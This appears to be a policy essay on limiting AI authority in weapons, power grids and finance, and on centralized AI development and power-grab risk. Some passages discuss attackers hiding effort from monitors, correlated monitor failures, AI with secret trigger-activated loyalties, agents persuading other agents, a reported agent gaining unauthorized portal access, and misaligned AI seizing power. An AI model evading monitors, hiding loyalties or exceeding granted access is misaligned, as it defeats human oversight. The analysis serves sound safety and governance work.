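In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The statement doesn't mention the use of AI in warning systems or in preparing options for leaders.

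The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026 may be broader, but it is much less certain. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Treasury secretary first says that the leaders agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person's approval for a single drone strike, while the second might require it only for the campaign. The Chinese account relayed by Global Times says that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

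US law limits AI most firmly in nuclear launch. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further and promised human involvement in actions critical to informing that decision. A later administration can drop that promise without Congress's approval.

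The main Pentagon rule for other weapons is Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a weapon can meet that standard and still choose its own targets once activated. Senior officials must review many such weapons before the armed forces develop or field them. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability, but Congress has not passed them.

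Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Support weakens when the commitment covers more than the final decision to use them. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, all among the seven, voted against the resolution.

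Talks on autonomous weapons have taken more than a decade. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument and will decide later whether to make it binding. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia did not. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers can block any of these measures.

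### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit what its model does. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after negotiations over a $200 million contract, in which the company refused to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, the company considers current models too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose" and argued that private companies should not dictate military operations.

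Courts have split over the designation, which rested on two rules. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked it in March 2026 and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other rule by two votes to one. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary.

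That fear has some basis, because a company that can change how a model behaves during a war has a kind of authority over the weapons that use it, and nobody elected the company. But a supplier's refusal is a weak limit, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. A refusal also doesn't take effect quickly for either the supplier or the Pentagon. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that the armed forces were still using Claude in their bombing campaign in Iran during the dispute. A law passed by Congress would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier.

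### Speed and the enemy's reply

The main military objection is that a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. This is true of some tasks. A ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, and jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. Rules can allow for both cases by letting automatic defences fire at incoming missiles, which have nobody on board, and by having an operator approve a drone's target before the drone flies into the jamming.

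The objection is much weaker for decisions to start or widen a war, where acting quickly on a false report can be worse than acting late. Suppose two countries have automated forces, and each strike has a 90% chance of provoking another from the other side. One mistaken strike then leads to an average total of 10 strikes. If both countries require human approval and officers stop half of the replies, the average falls to 1.8. If only one country requires approval, it falls to between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on which side made the mistake. In this example, one country can achieve most of the reduction without the enemy's cooperation, although it may suffer militarily by holding back if the first strike was deliberate.

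This also partly answers the objection that nobody can see whether a rival complies. A drone that waits for approval can look like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no method exists to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Two states could sign an agreement and then each rely on a model that leads it to break that agreement.

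Inspectors could watch a launch exercise to confirm that the equipment won't work without two people, or examine tamper-resistant records of who approved past strikes. Neither check would rule out a hidden wartime mode that bypasses human approval. Limits are therefore more dependable when a state would want to keep them even if its rival cheated. Human control of nuclear launch is probably such a limit. A ban on autonomous drones may not be, because a country that expects to lose a war without them has a strong reason to cheat.

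### Soldiers who refuse

Human approval protects against a power grab only if the people who give it might refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament acted slowly or reluctantly, and legislators voted within hours to end it. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed.

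Obedient machines could remove the safeguard of people refusing unlawful orders, even if a human remains formally in control. Suppose an unlawful operation needs 20 units, and each unit's commander has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If one operator with the same chance of refusing directs 20 drone units instead, the chance of a refusal falls to 10%. Real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers watch what others do, and one refusal may not stop the operation. But a leader who needs fewer people can more easily choose loyal ones.

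Engineers could instead build weapons that refuse unlawful orders. An AI system would often lack the facts to judge whether an order was lawful, and an enemy might learn to trigger its refusals. Someone would also have to decide what counts as unlawful, and a leader planning a coup would try to control that decision. The Washington ruling adds a practical obstacle because the judges treated restrictions built into Claude as a reason the Pentagon could reject it.

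Limiting how many armed systems one person may command would preserve more of the old safeguard. It would also reduce the personnel savings that make drones attractive to armies, so legislators could start with forces that operate at home, where a coup is the greater danger and speed against a foreign army matters least.

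## Limits on AI authority over infrastructure and finance

Running a power grid or a stock exchange takes thousands of small decisions an hour, many of them too fast for a person to approve. Companies that hand this work to AI therefore need limits that hold when nobody is watching. There are five main kinds:

- Read-only access lets a system see data but not send commands.
- A cap restricts how much a system can spend, or switch on and off, in a given time.
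- An approval rule makes a system wait for a person before it does anything irreversible.
- A physical interlock is equipment that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software orders.
- Manual fallback means that staff can disconnect the system and do its work themselves.

Limits on AI authority over infrastructure and finance, like limits on AI weapons, reduce the risks from accidents, misuse and loss of control. With fewer accidents, governments are also less likely to mistake one for an attack. The limits do little to prevent a power grab unless several people must agree to lift them.

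The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows the danger of replacing hardware interlocks with software. An earlier model had hardware that blocked the beam when the settings were wrong. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25, and between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, at least three of them fatal. The earlier model had one of the same software faults, but its interlocks kept the fault from hurting anyone.

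### An agent that balances a power grid

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand in a region that needs 10,000 megawatts. The agent forecasts demand, orders power stations and batteries to raise or lower their output, and can disconnect districts in an emergency.

| Limit | Rule for this agent | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | It can read the power stations' safety systems but can't send them commands | The agent, or someone who hijacks it, turns off safety equipment | Operators believe a wrong forecast |
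| Cap | It can change output by at most 100 megawatts every five minutes | One bad command causes a large shortfall | A small error continues for hours |
| Approval | It must ask before disconnecting a district | It blacks out a city for no reason | A busy operator approves without checking |
| Physical interlock | Relays disconnect any line that carries too much current | A wrong command burns out equipment | The disconnected lines leave people without power |
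| Manual fallback | Operators can return to the old control system | The agent crashes or behaves strangely | Nobody notices the fault, or staff have forgotten the old system |

If a faulty sensor made the agent underestimate demand by 1,000 megawatts, it might cut that much output at once and black out much of the region. With the cap, the same cut would take about 50 minutes. Reserves could cover the first 100 megawatts while operators looked for the cause.

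But if 10 companies on the same grid used the same agent and it misread the weather in the same way for all of them, they could remove 1,000 megawatts in five minutes without any company exceeding its cap. The grid therefore also needs a cap on the agents' combined changes. If a large power station failed, a company's cap would keep its agent from replacing the lost output quickly, so the company would still need conventional automatic reserves.

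An interlock protects equipment only while nobody can reprogram it. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, where someone had left a physical key in the position that allows reprogramming. The controllers shut the plant down before anyone was hurt.

### The Flash Crash

Automated trading provides the best-documented cases of machine authority going wrong, although most trading programs follow much simpler rules than AI agents do. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010). The sequence below comes mainly from the official investigation, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. The E-mini is a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

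| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company's program started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000 |
| Shortly before 2:45:28 | In 14 seconds, these traders bought and sold 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the exchange paused trading for five seconds |
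| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, sold for one cent |
| 3:08 | Most prices were back to normal |

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that the fund's program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within seconds, were passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. If volume doubled from 30,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales would double from 2,700 to 5,400 a minute. A rule that stopped the program after a large fall in price would have broken this loop.

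Human approval would have been too slow by the end of the E-mini's fall. In a letter to the SEC, the US stock market regulator, the exchange's owner said that the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds.

The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues find that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. They and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far fewer than the fund was selling. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators' commissioners, concludes that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing orders he planned to cancel.

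Safety limits at individual firms made the fall in share prices on May 6, 2010 worse. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that firms withdrew from the market when prices crossed their internal thresholds. These withdrawals protected each firm but left hardly anyone to buy. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) counts more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, some as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, a remedy that a grid operator doesn't have after a blackout.

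### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had updated its software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning, but a technician had copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and orders for the new programme activated it.

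That function should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. Knight had since moved the part of the program that kept count, so the function never stopped. The server generated millions of its own orders from 212 customer orders, which led to more than four million trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, those servers failed in the same way.

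Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. The company ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If the server had refused new orders once the account reached its limit, the loss could hardly have exceeded $2 million. Knight's engineers attempted a manual fallback before they knew which part was faulty, and this made things worse. A switch that stopped all the company's orders would have been safer because they could have used it without finding the fault first.

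### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. On the day of the Flash Crash, the E-mini's breaker was set to act when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six points. It paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still place or cancel orders, and an auction then set the new price. CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that the contract then rose by more than 40 points.

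CME Group (2010) used this episode to argue for similar pauses in every market. It has an interest in praising its own circuit breaker, and a single recovery can't prove that prices would otherwise have kept falling. But the fund's program kept selling for several minutes after the pause, which suggests that prices recovered because buyers had time to return.

Halts can also move a problem elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and two other companies that afternoon, but CME Group notes that orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, where prices kept falling. US regulators later introduced pauses that stop trading in a share on every exchange. On 24 August 2015, these rules triggered nearly 1,300 halts. Many investment funds traded far from the value of the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't price a fund while shares it held were halted.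 Encyclopedia.pub describes the post-2010 rules as inadequate that day.

A circuit breaker can cause the selling it is meant to stop, because investors who expect a halt hurry to sell before it happens. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in share prices and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that when trading resumed after the first halt, investors rushed to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night.

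The US market-wide circuit breaker halts trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7% and again at 13%, and closes it for the day at 20%. It halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Circuit breakers are most useful against errors and brief shortages of buyers, since a pause can't fix a fall caused by bad news. Grid operators have no equivalent, because customers keep using electricity while engineers work out a response.

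### When many agents share a model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, examine what happens when many financial companies use agents built on the same AI model. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They start with a single agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

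Monitoring and the ability to reverse mistakes can reduce most of this harm. The paper's main claim is that only prevention can reduce irreversible harm, such as a payment that nobody can recover. Prevention means removing the agent's ability to take the harmful action. A bank could deny the agent permission to make large payments or send them through a separate process that the agent can't authorise. Human approval also counts as prevention if the agent can't bypass it, but an alarm that sounds after the payment doesn't.

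The proof uses the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Suppose an irreversible error occurs in 0.59% of cases and costs at least $50,000. These errors then make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least $29,500, however good the monitoring is. A bank that tolerates an average loss of $2,500 in the worst 1% of cases must use prevention.

This result depends on the assumption that review never stops the irreversible action in time. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review sometimes does, the minimum loss shrinks in proportion. If review stops 90% of such actions, the minimum is $2,950, still above the bank's limit. At 95% it is $1,475, and the proof no longer rules out relying on review. Whether the result applies therefore depends on the particular system, and each bank would have to test whether its reviewers can act before the money leaves.

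The paper reaches a similar conclusion about defensive AI. In its model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that monitors can see and a hidden one, and irreversible harm comes through the hidden route. As the defender spends more on detection, the share of effort going into the hidden route rises from 14% to 99.8%, and this harm more than doubles. Using AI for prevention reduces the harm. Once the attacker in the model is capable enough, any spending on detection makes things worse.

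That last result, which assumes that criminals' total effort is fixed, is too strong to guide a real budget. Better detection may make some criminals give up, reducing the total effort. It can also reveal which permissions a company should remove. The more modest conclusion, that monitoring can't replace limits on irreversible actions, doesn't depend on that assumption.

Nagaraj and Lee also find that adding more monitors of the same kind soon stops helping. If N equally accurate monitors have errors with correlation r, the variance of their average error is

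σ² × ((1 − r)/N + r),

where σ² is the variance for one monitor. With a correlation of 0.3, 10 monitors have 37% of a single monitor's variance and 100 have about 31%. No number of them can get below 30%. If their errors were independent, 10 monitors would get down to 10%. Nobody knows the correlation for real AI monitors, but companies can lower it by using different models and different data.

In one paper's simulated network of 200 firms, each firm spends too little on prevention because it ignores the harm its failures do to others. Requiring firms to spend the amount that is best for the whole network cuts expected harm by 39%. The paper's numbers are all illustrative, so the 39% isn't a forecast. The paper recommends limiting how many institutions depend on one model and supervising that model's provider as a critical supplier, which it says no authority yet does.

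### Official guidance and actual use

The most detailed advice for infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with partners in six other countries. It covers systems that control physical equipment, such as those in dams and water treatment plants. It says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these systems, because the models can invent plausible but false answers.

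CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network for AI to analyse, so that the AI system needs no lasting connection into that network. Where AI does control equipment, they recommend involving people in critical decisions and returning to conventional or manual control when performance falls below a threshold. They also advise operators to keep practising manual skills and to seek purchase contracts that let them turn AI features off. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each operator to decide where to set a cap on AI authority.

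Financial authorities rely largely on rules they wrote for earlier kinds of automation. Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in December 2025 that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority users meant to give them.

Evidence on adoption is thin and quickly goes out of date. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI. They reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses but full autonomy in only 2%. The 2% share may have grown a lot since then. In industry, according to CISA, some local controllers use small predictive models, while language models are mostly found in office systems. There seems to be no public count of AI agents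 that can operate infrastructure.

Since 2018, Google has let an AI system directly control cooling in some of its data centres. The AI system sends instructions every five minutes, a local control system checks them against the operators' limits, and staff can take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. A failed power grid is much more dangerous than overheated computers, but the same separation between the AI system and the controller that checks it could also work for a grid.

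### How limits wear away

Approval becomes routine when people have to give it too often. An operator who gets 200 requests in a 12-hour shift has less than four minutes for each, even with no other work. CISA warns that false alarms add to the load. Companies can allow small actions without approval, up to a cap, and require approval for irreversible ones. They can also plant bad requests to measure how many the operator catches, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans.

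A good record creates pressure to relax a cap. If the grid company raised its agent's cap by 10% every quarter, 100 megawatts would become about 670 after five years, though no single increase would look reckless. As with recovery drills, a clean record may be partly due to luck, so each increase should require new tests at the higher level and expire unless someone renews it.

Competition adds to this pressure. An energy trader whose agent waits 10 minutes for approval will lose deals to one whose agent doesn't. Knight wrote its new code for a programme that regulators had approved only about a month before it opened, and companies that were ready on the first day could expect more business. Regulators can remove some of this pressure by imposing the same caps on everyone, but they also have to check that software enforces them. US rules already required brokers to have automatic controls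 on their orders when Knight failed.

Small permissions can also combine into a large one. An agent that is allowed to read network diagrams and send work orders to repair crews can get a crew to open a switch, even if it has no permission to operate switches itself. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a company that reviews permissions one at a time will miss most of the combinations. It should instead assess the worst outcome the agent could cause by using all its permissions together.

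A capable system may also obtain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agent did on the Australian Medicare portal. A read-only account is a weak limit if the agent can find another way in. A one-way data link is stronger because it has no equipment for carrying commands back. But Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents exchange messages in ordinary language, so a hijacked agent could persuade a second agent to use its permissions. Separating their networks doesn't prevent this if the agents can still exchange messages.

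### The cost of refusing automation

Human control isn't always safer. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and operators did not realise that power lines were failing. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An independent AI monitor with read-only access might have warned the operators at little risk.

The choice is harder when an AI must control a system to be useful. Suppose a company's human operators cause 10 small outages a year. An AI agent would halve that number but have a 1% annual chance of a failure as bad as 1,000 small outages. Its expected annual harm would be 5 + 10 = 15 small outages, so the company should refuse it. If interlocks and a cap on its authority limited the rare failure to the equivalent of 100 small outages, its expected harm would fall to 5 + 1 = 6, and refusing the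 agent would do more harm than using it.

Whether the savings from letting an AI agent operate equipment justify the risk depends on how much damage a rare failure could do, which a company can't learn from a few years of normal operation. It can measure the savings within months, so it will tend to give them too much weight. Where nobody can put a credible upper limit on the damage, an agent should have read-only access, and people or conventional controls should operate the equipment.

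## Centralized AI development: less misuse, greater danger of a power grab

Somebody has to set the limits on what AI systems may do and decide when to lift them. If only a few people hold that power, the limits are easier to enforce, but the power is also easier to abuse. Centralizing AI development creates the same tradeoff on a larger scale.

### Forms of centralization

People who propose centralized AI may mean any of four things:

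| What a few people would control | Example | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier projects | A government merges the leading companies into one laboratory | Whoever runs the laboratory |
| Access to models | Only vetted users can use the best hacking model | Those users, and whoever vets them |
| Chips | One agency licenses every large purchase and can switch the chips off | The agency |
| Policing of use | One agency monitors what people ask AI systems to do | The agency and the officials it reports to |

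A country can adopt one form of centralization without the others. A single national laboratory could sell its models to everyone, and ten competing companies could all depend on one agency for their chips. In late 2026 the United States has several competing frontier developers, but some of them let only selected customers use their models' strongest hacking capabilities. That limits misuse without slowing competition between them. Merging the developers would end that competition, but it would keep models from terrorists only if the merged laboratory also restricted access.

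### The case for fewer projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether to merge all Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, call it a rough research note. The case for a merger depends on several premises, and some are much stronger than others.

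One premise is that fewer developers mean fewer chances for a dangerous model to reach the public. When several companies have such a model, the least careful one can make it available to everyone by publishing the weights, which nobody can then recall. This reasoning is convincing when applied to the companies that merge, but many of the best open-weight models come from China, and an American merger would not stop Chinese developers from publishing theirs.

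Another premise is that one laboratory is easier to protect from thieves. It has fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and probably more help from government agencies. If thieves have an independent 5% chance of stealing the model weights from each of five companies, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 23%, compared with 5% for a single, equally secure laboratory. However, the single laboratory would be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. If it were very large, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

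Forethought concludes that a merger would be more likely to keep model weights from terrorists than from China, which can put more effort into stealing them. Hadshar and Davidson also see no reason why the government couldn't protect several companies, though they say they are not security experts.

A merger should also reduce the pressure Western companies put on one another to hurry. How much this helps depends on the alternative, since good regulation could slow competing companies too. Competition also has some benefits for safety, because companies look for faults in their rivals' models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can recognise them. Hadshar and Davidson thought it fairly feasible to regulate the bad effects of this competition. The United States still seems to have no federal law that does this, so the alternative to a merger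 now looks somewhat worse than they assumed.

The weakest premise is that a merger would also ease the race with China. The argument for it is that the merged laboratory could pool its chips, extend its lead and spend the extra time on safety. Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons for doubt:

- China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, and try harder to steal American models.
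- It might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of advanced chips.
- Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the merged laboratory.
- If politicians had created the laboratory to beat China, they would find it hard to justify a pause, even with a large lead.

Their best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify. The political obstacle to a pause is especially serious because it could waste a lead that the merger had extended.

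### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for central power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

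Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. This made them what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a technology that is harmful but does not destroy civilization by default. He imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough to build a nuclear weapon. Governments could have tried to keep the method secret, but students would eventually have rediscovered it.

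Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

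If mass destruction became easy, policing would have to be almost perfect to prevent it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit it and could not be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed.

Bostrom describes a system, the "High-tech Panopticon", that might be reliable enough. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would look for suspicious activity, and officers could send police or a drone. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so it would have to exist beforehand.

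Surveillance at home doesn't stop states from attacking each other, and may make war worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. He therefore argues that some technologies would also require a global authority able to compel states. But if people with a harmful ideology took control of that authority, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

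Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and doesn't judge whether the benefits of such powers outweigh their dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue.

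The small number of would-be attackers is reassuring only while attacks remain difficult. If one in a thousand of those 8,000 people had the necessary skill, only eight would be dangerous, and ordinary police work might stop them. An AI model that supplied the skill to the rest would remove that protection. That risk is a reason to strictly control the few capabilities that could kill millions, a much narrower measure than universal surveillance. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

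### How a small group could seize power

Past coups needed many people's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They identify three dangers.

AI could replace the people whose help a coup requires, including soldiers, the officials who run the ministries, and the engineers who keep the electricity on afterwards. If AI systems that obey only the head of state do all this work, there may be nobody left who could refuse to take part.

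AI systems could also have secret loyalties, for example to the head of the company that trained them. If such a model helps to train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on. Ordinary tests might not reveal the loyalty. For example, if a four-word phrase activates it, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ possible phrases, far too many to try.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use thousands of copies to plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons and persuade the public, while opponents had only older models or none. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which AI progress accelerates so much that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

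All three dangers require more capable and reliable AI than today's. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning about how coups work, which doesn't yield a probability.

A power grab may also make loss of control more likely. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with power and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that when power is extremely concentrated, AI systems working for the powerful may already have a great deal of power themselves. They would then need less ability to take over, and a weaker desire for power would be enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

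### Two verdicts on a national project

A single project makes secret loyalties and exclusive access more likely, according to Forethought. It has no rivals whose experts could expose a hidden loyalty, and no competitors that force it to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president could concentrate on one project instead of dividing attention among five companies.

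Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but guess that it would probably be bad because of the danger from concentrated power. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who puts it much higher could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger, provided it reduced the risk from misalignment.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by researchers who consider loss of control the default outcome of superintelligence, also opposes a national project. The table shows the paper's ratings for four possible futures. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

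| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies develop AI with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| States build the ability to halt AI development together, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

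Researchers who favour an international halt rate a national project better than lightly regulated companies only on misuse, and worse on war and lock-in. Their ratings are for a project that tries to dominate other countries, which a merger need not do. Still, people with very different views on misalignment agree that a merger would do most to reduce misuse and would make concentrated power more dangerous.

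### The break-even point

In the invented five-pathway example, misuse and a power grab each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose centralization halves the risk from misuse to 1.5% and raises the risk of a power grab to x. Total risk stays the same if

(1 − 0.015) × (1 − x) = (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.03),

which gives x ≈ 4.5%. Centralization lowers total risk only while the risk of a power grab stays below that limit. The limit changes if centralization also affects other pathways:

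| Effect of centralization | Power-grab risk must stay below |
|---|---|
| Misuse falls from 3% to 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Misuse falls to 1.5%, and loss of control from 4% to 3.5% | 5% |
| Misuse falls to 1.5%, but loss of control rises to 4.5% because China hurries | 4% |
| The same, and war rises from 2% to 2.5% | 3.5% |

The race with China thus makes a large difference. If a merger eases the race, the risk of a power grab can rise by two thirds before total risk increases. If a merger makes both loss of control and war more likely, that limit is only about a sixth.

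The starting risks matter just as much. If misuse begins at 6% and a power grab at 1%, halving misuse is worth it as long as a power grab becomes less than four times as likely. If misuse begins at 1% and a power grab at 5%, raising the risk of a power grab by a tenth, to 5.5%, cancels the benefit of halving misuse. Nobody knows which starting risks are closer to the truth.

How well a government would design the project is also uncertain. Suppose the risk of a power grab is 3.5% with a well-designed project and 8% with a badly designed one. If centralization only halves misuse, it lowers expected risk when the chance of a bad design is below about 22%. Forethought likewise argues that the difference between good and bad versions of a project is larger than the difference between having one project and having several, and it recommends working on better versions of both arrangements.

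The calculation also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A society may recover from a terrible epidemic but not from a dictatorship that can prevent every rebellion. Counting the dictatorship as twice as bad lowers the basic limit from 4.5% to about 3.75%. Expecting AI-designed pathogens to cause extinction might raise it. If, for every five coup attempts that succeed, another leaves AI in control, the basic limit falls to about 4.2%, because each increase in power grabs also brings more losses of control.

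### Surveillance and open release

Surveillance and open release involve this trade-off in opposite directions. Surveillance makes misuse harder by giving some people power over everyone else. Open release, in which a developer publishes its model's weights, prevents exclusive access by giving the model to everyone, including terrorists.

Surveillance tends to spread beyond its original purpose. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a future in which governments need surveillance to stop people with dangerous AI, but "mission creep" leads to totalitarian rule. Martin considers stable totalitarianism unlikely but severe, and notes that protecting people from both terrorists and this kind of surveillance may require seemingly contradictory measures. In a minor example from England in 2008, Poole's council used powers under a surveillance law often associated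 with terrorism to watch a family for about three weeks and find out whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal later ruled the council had acted unlawfully.

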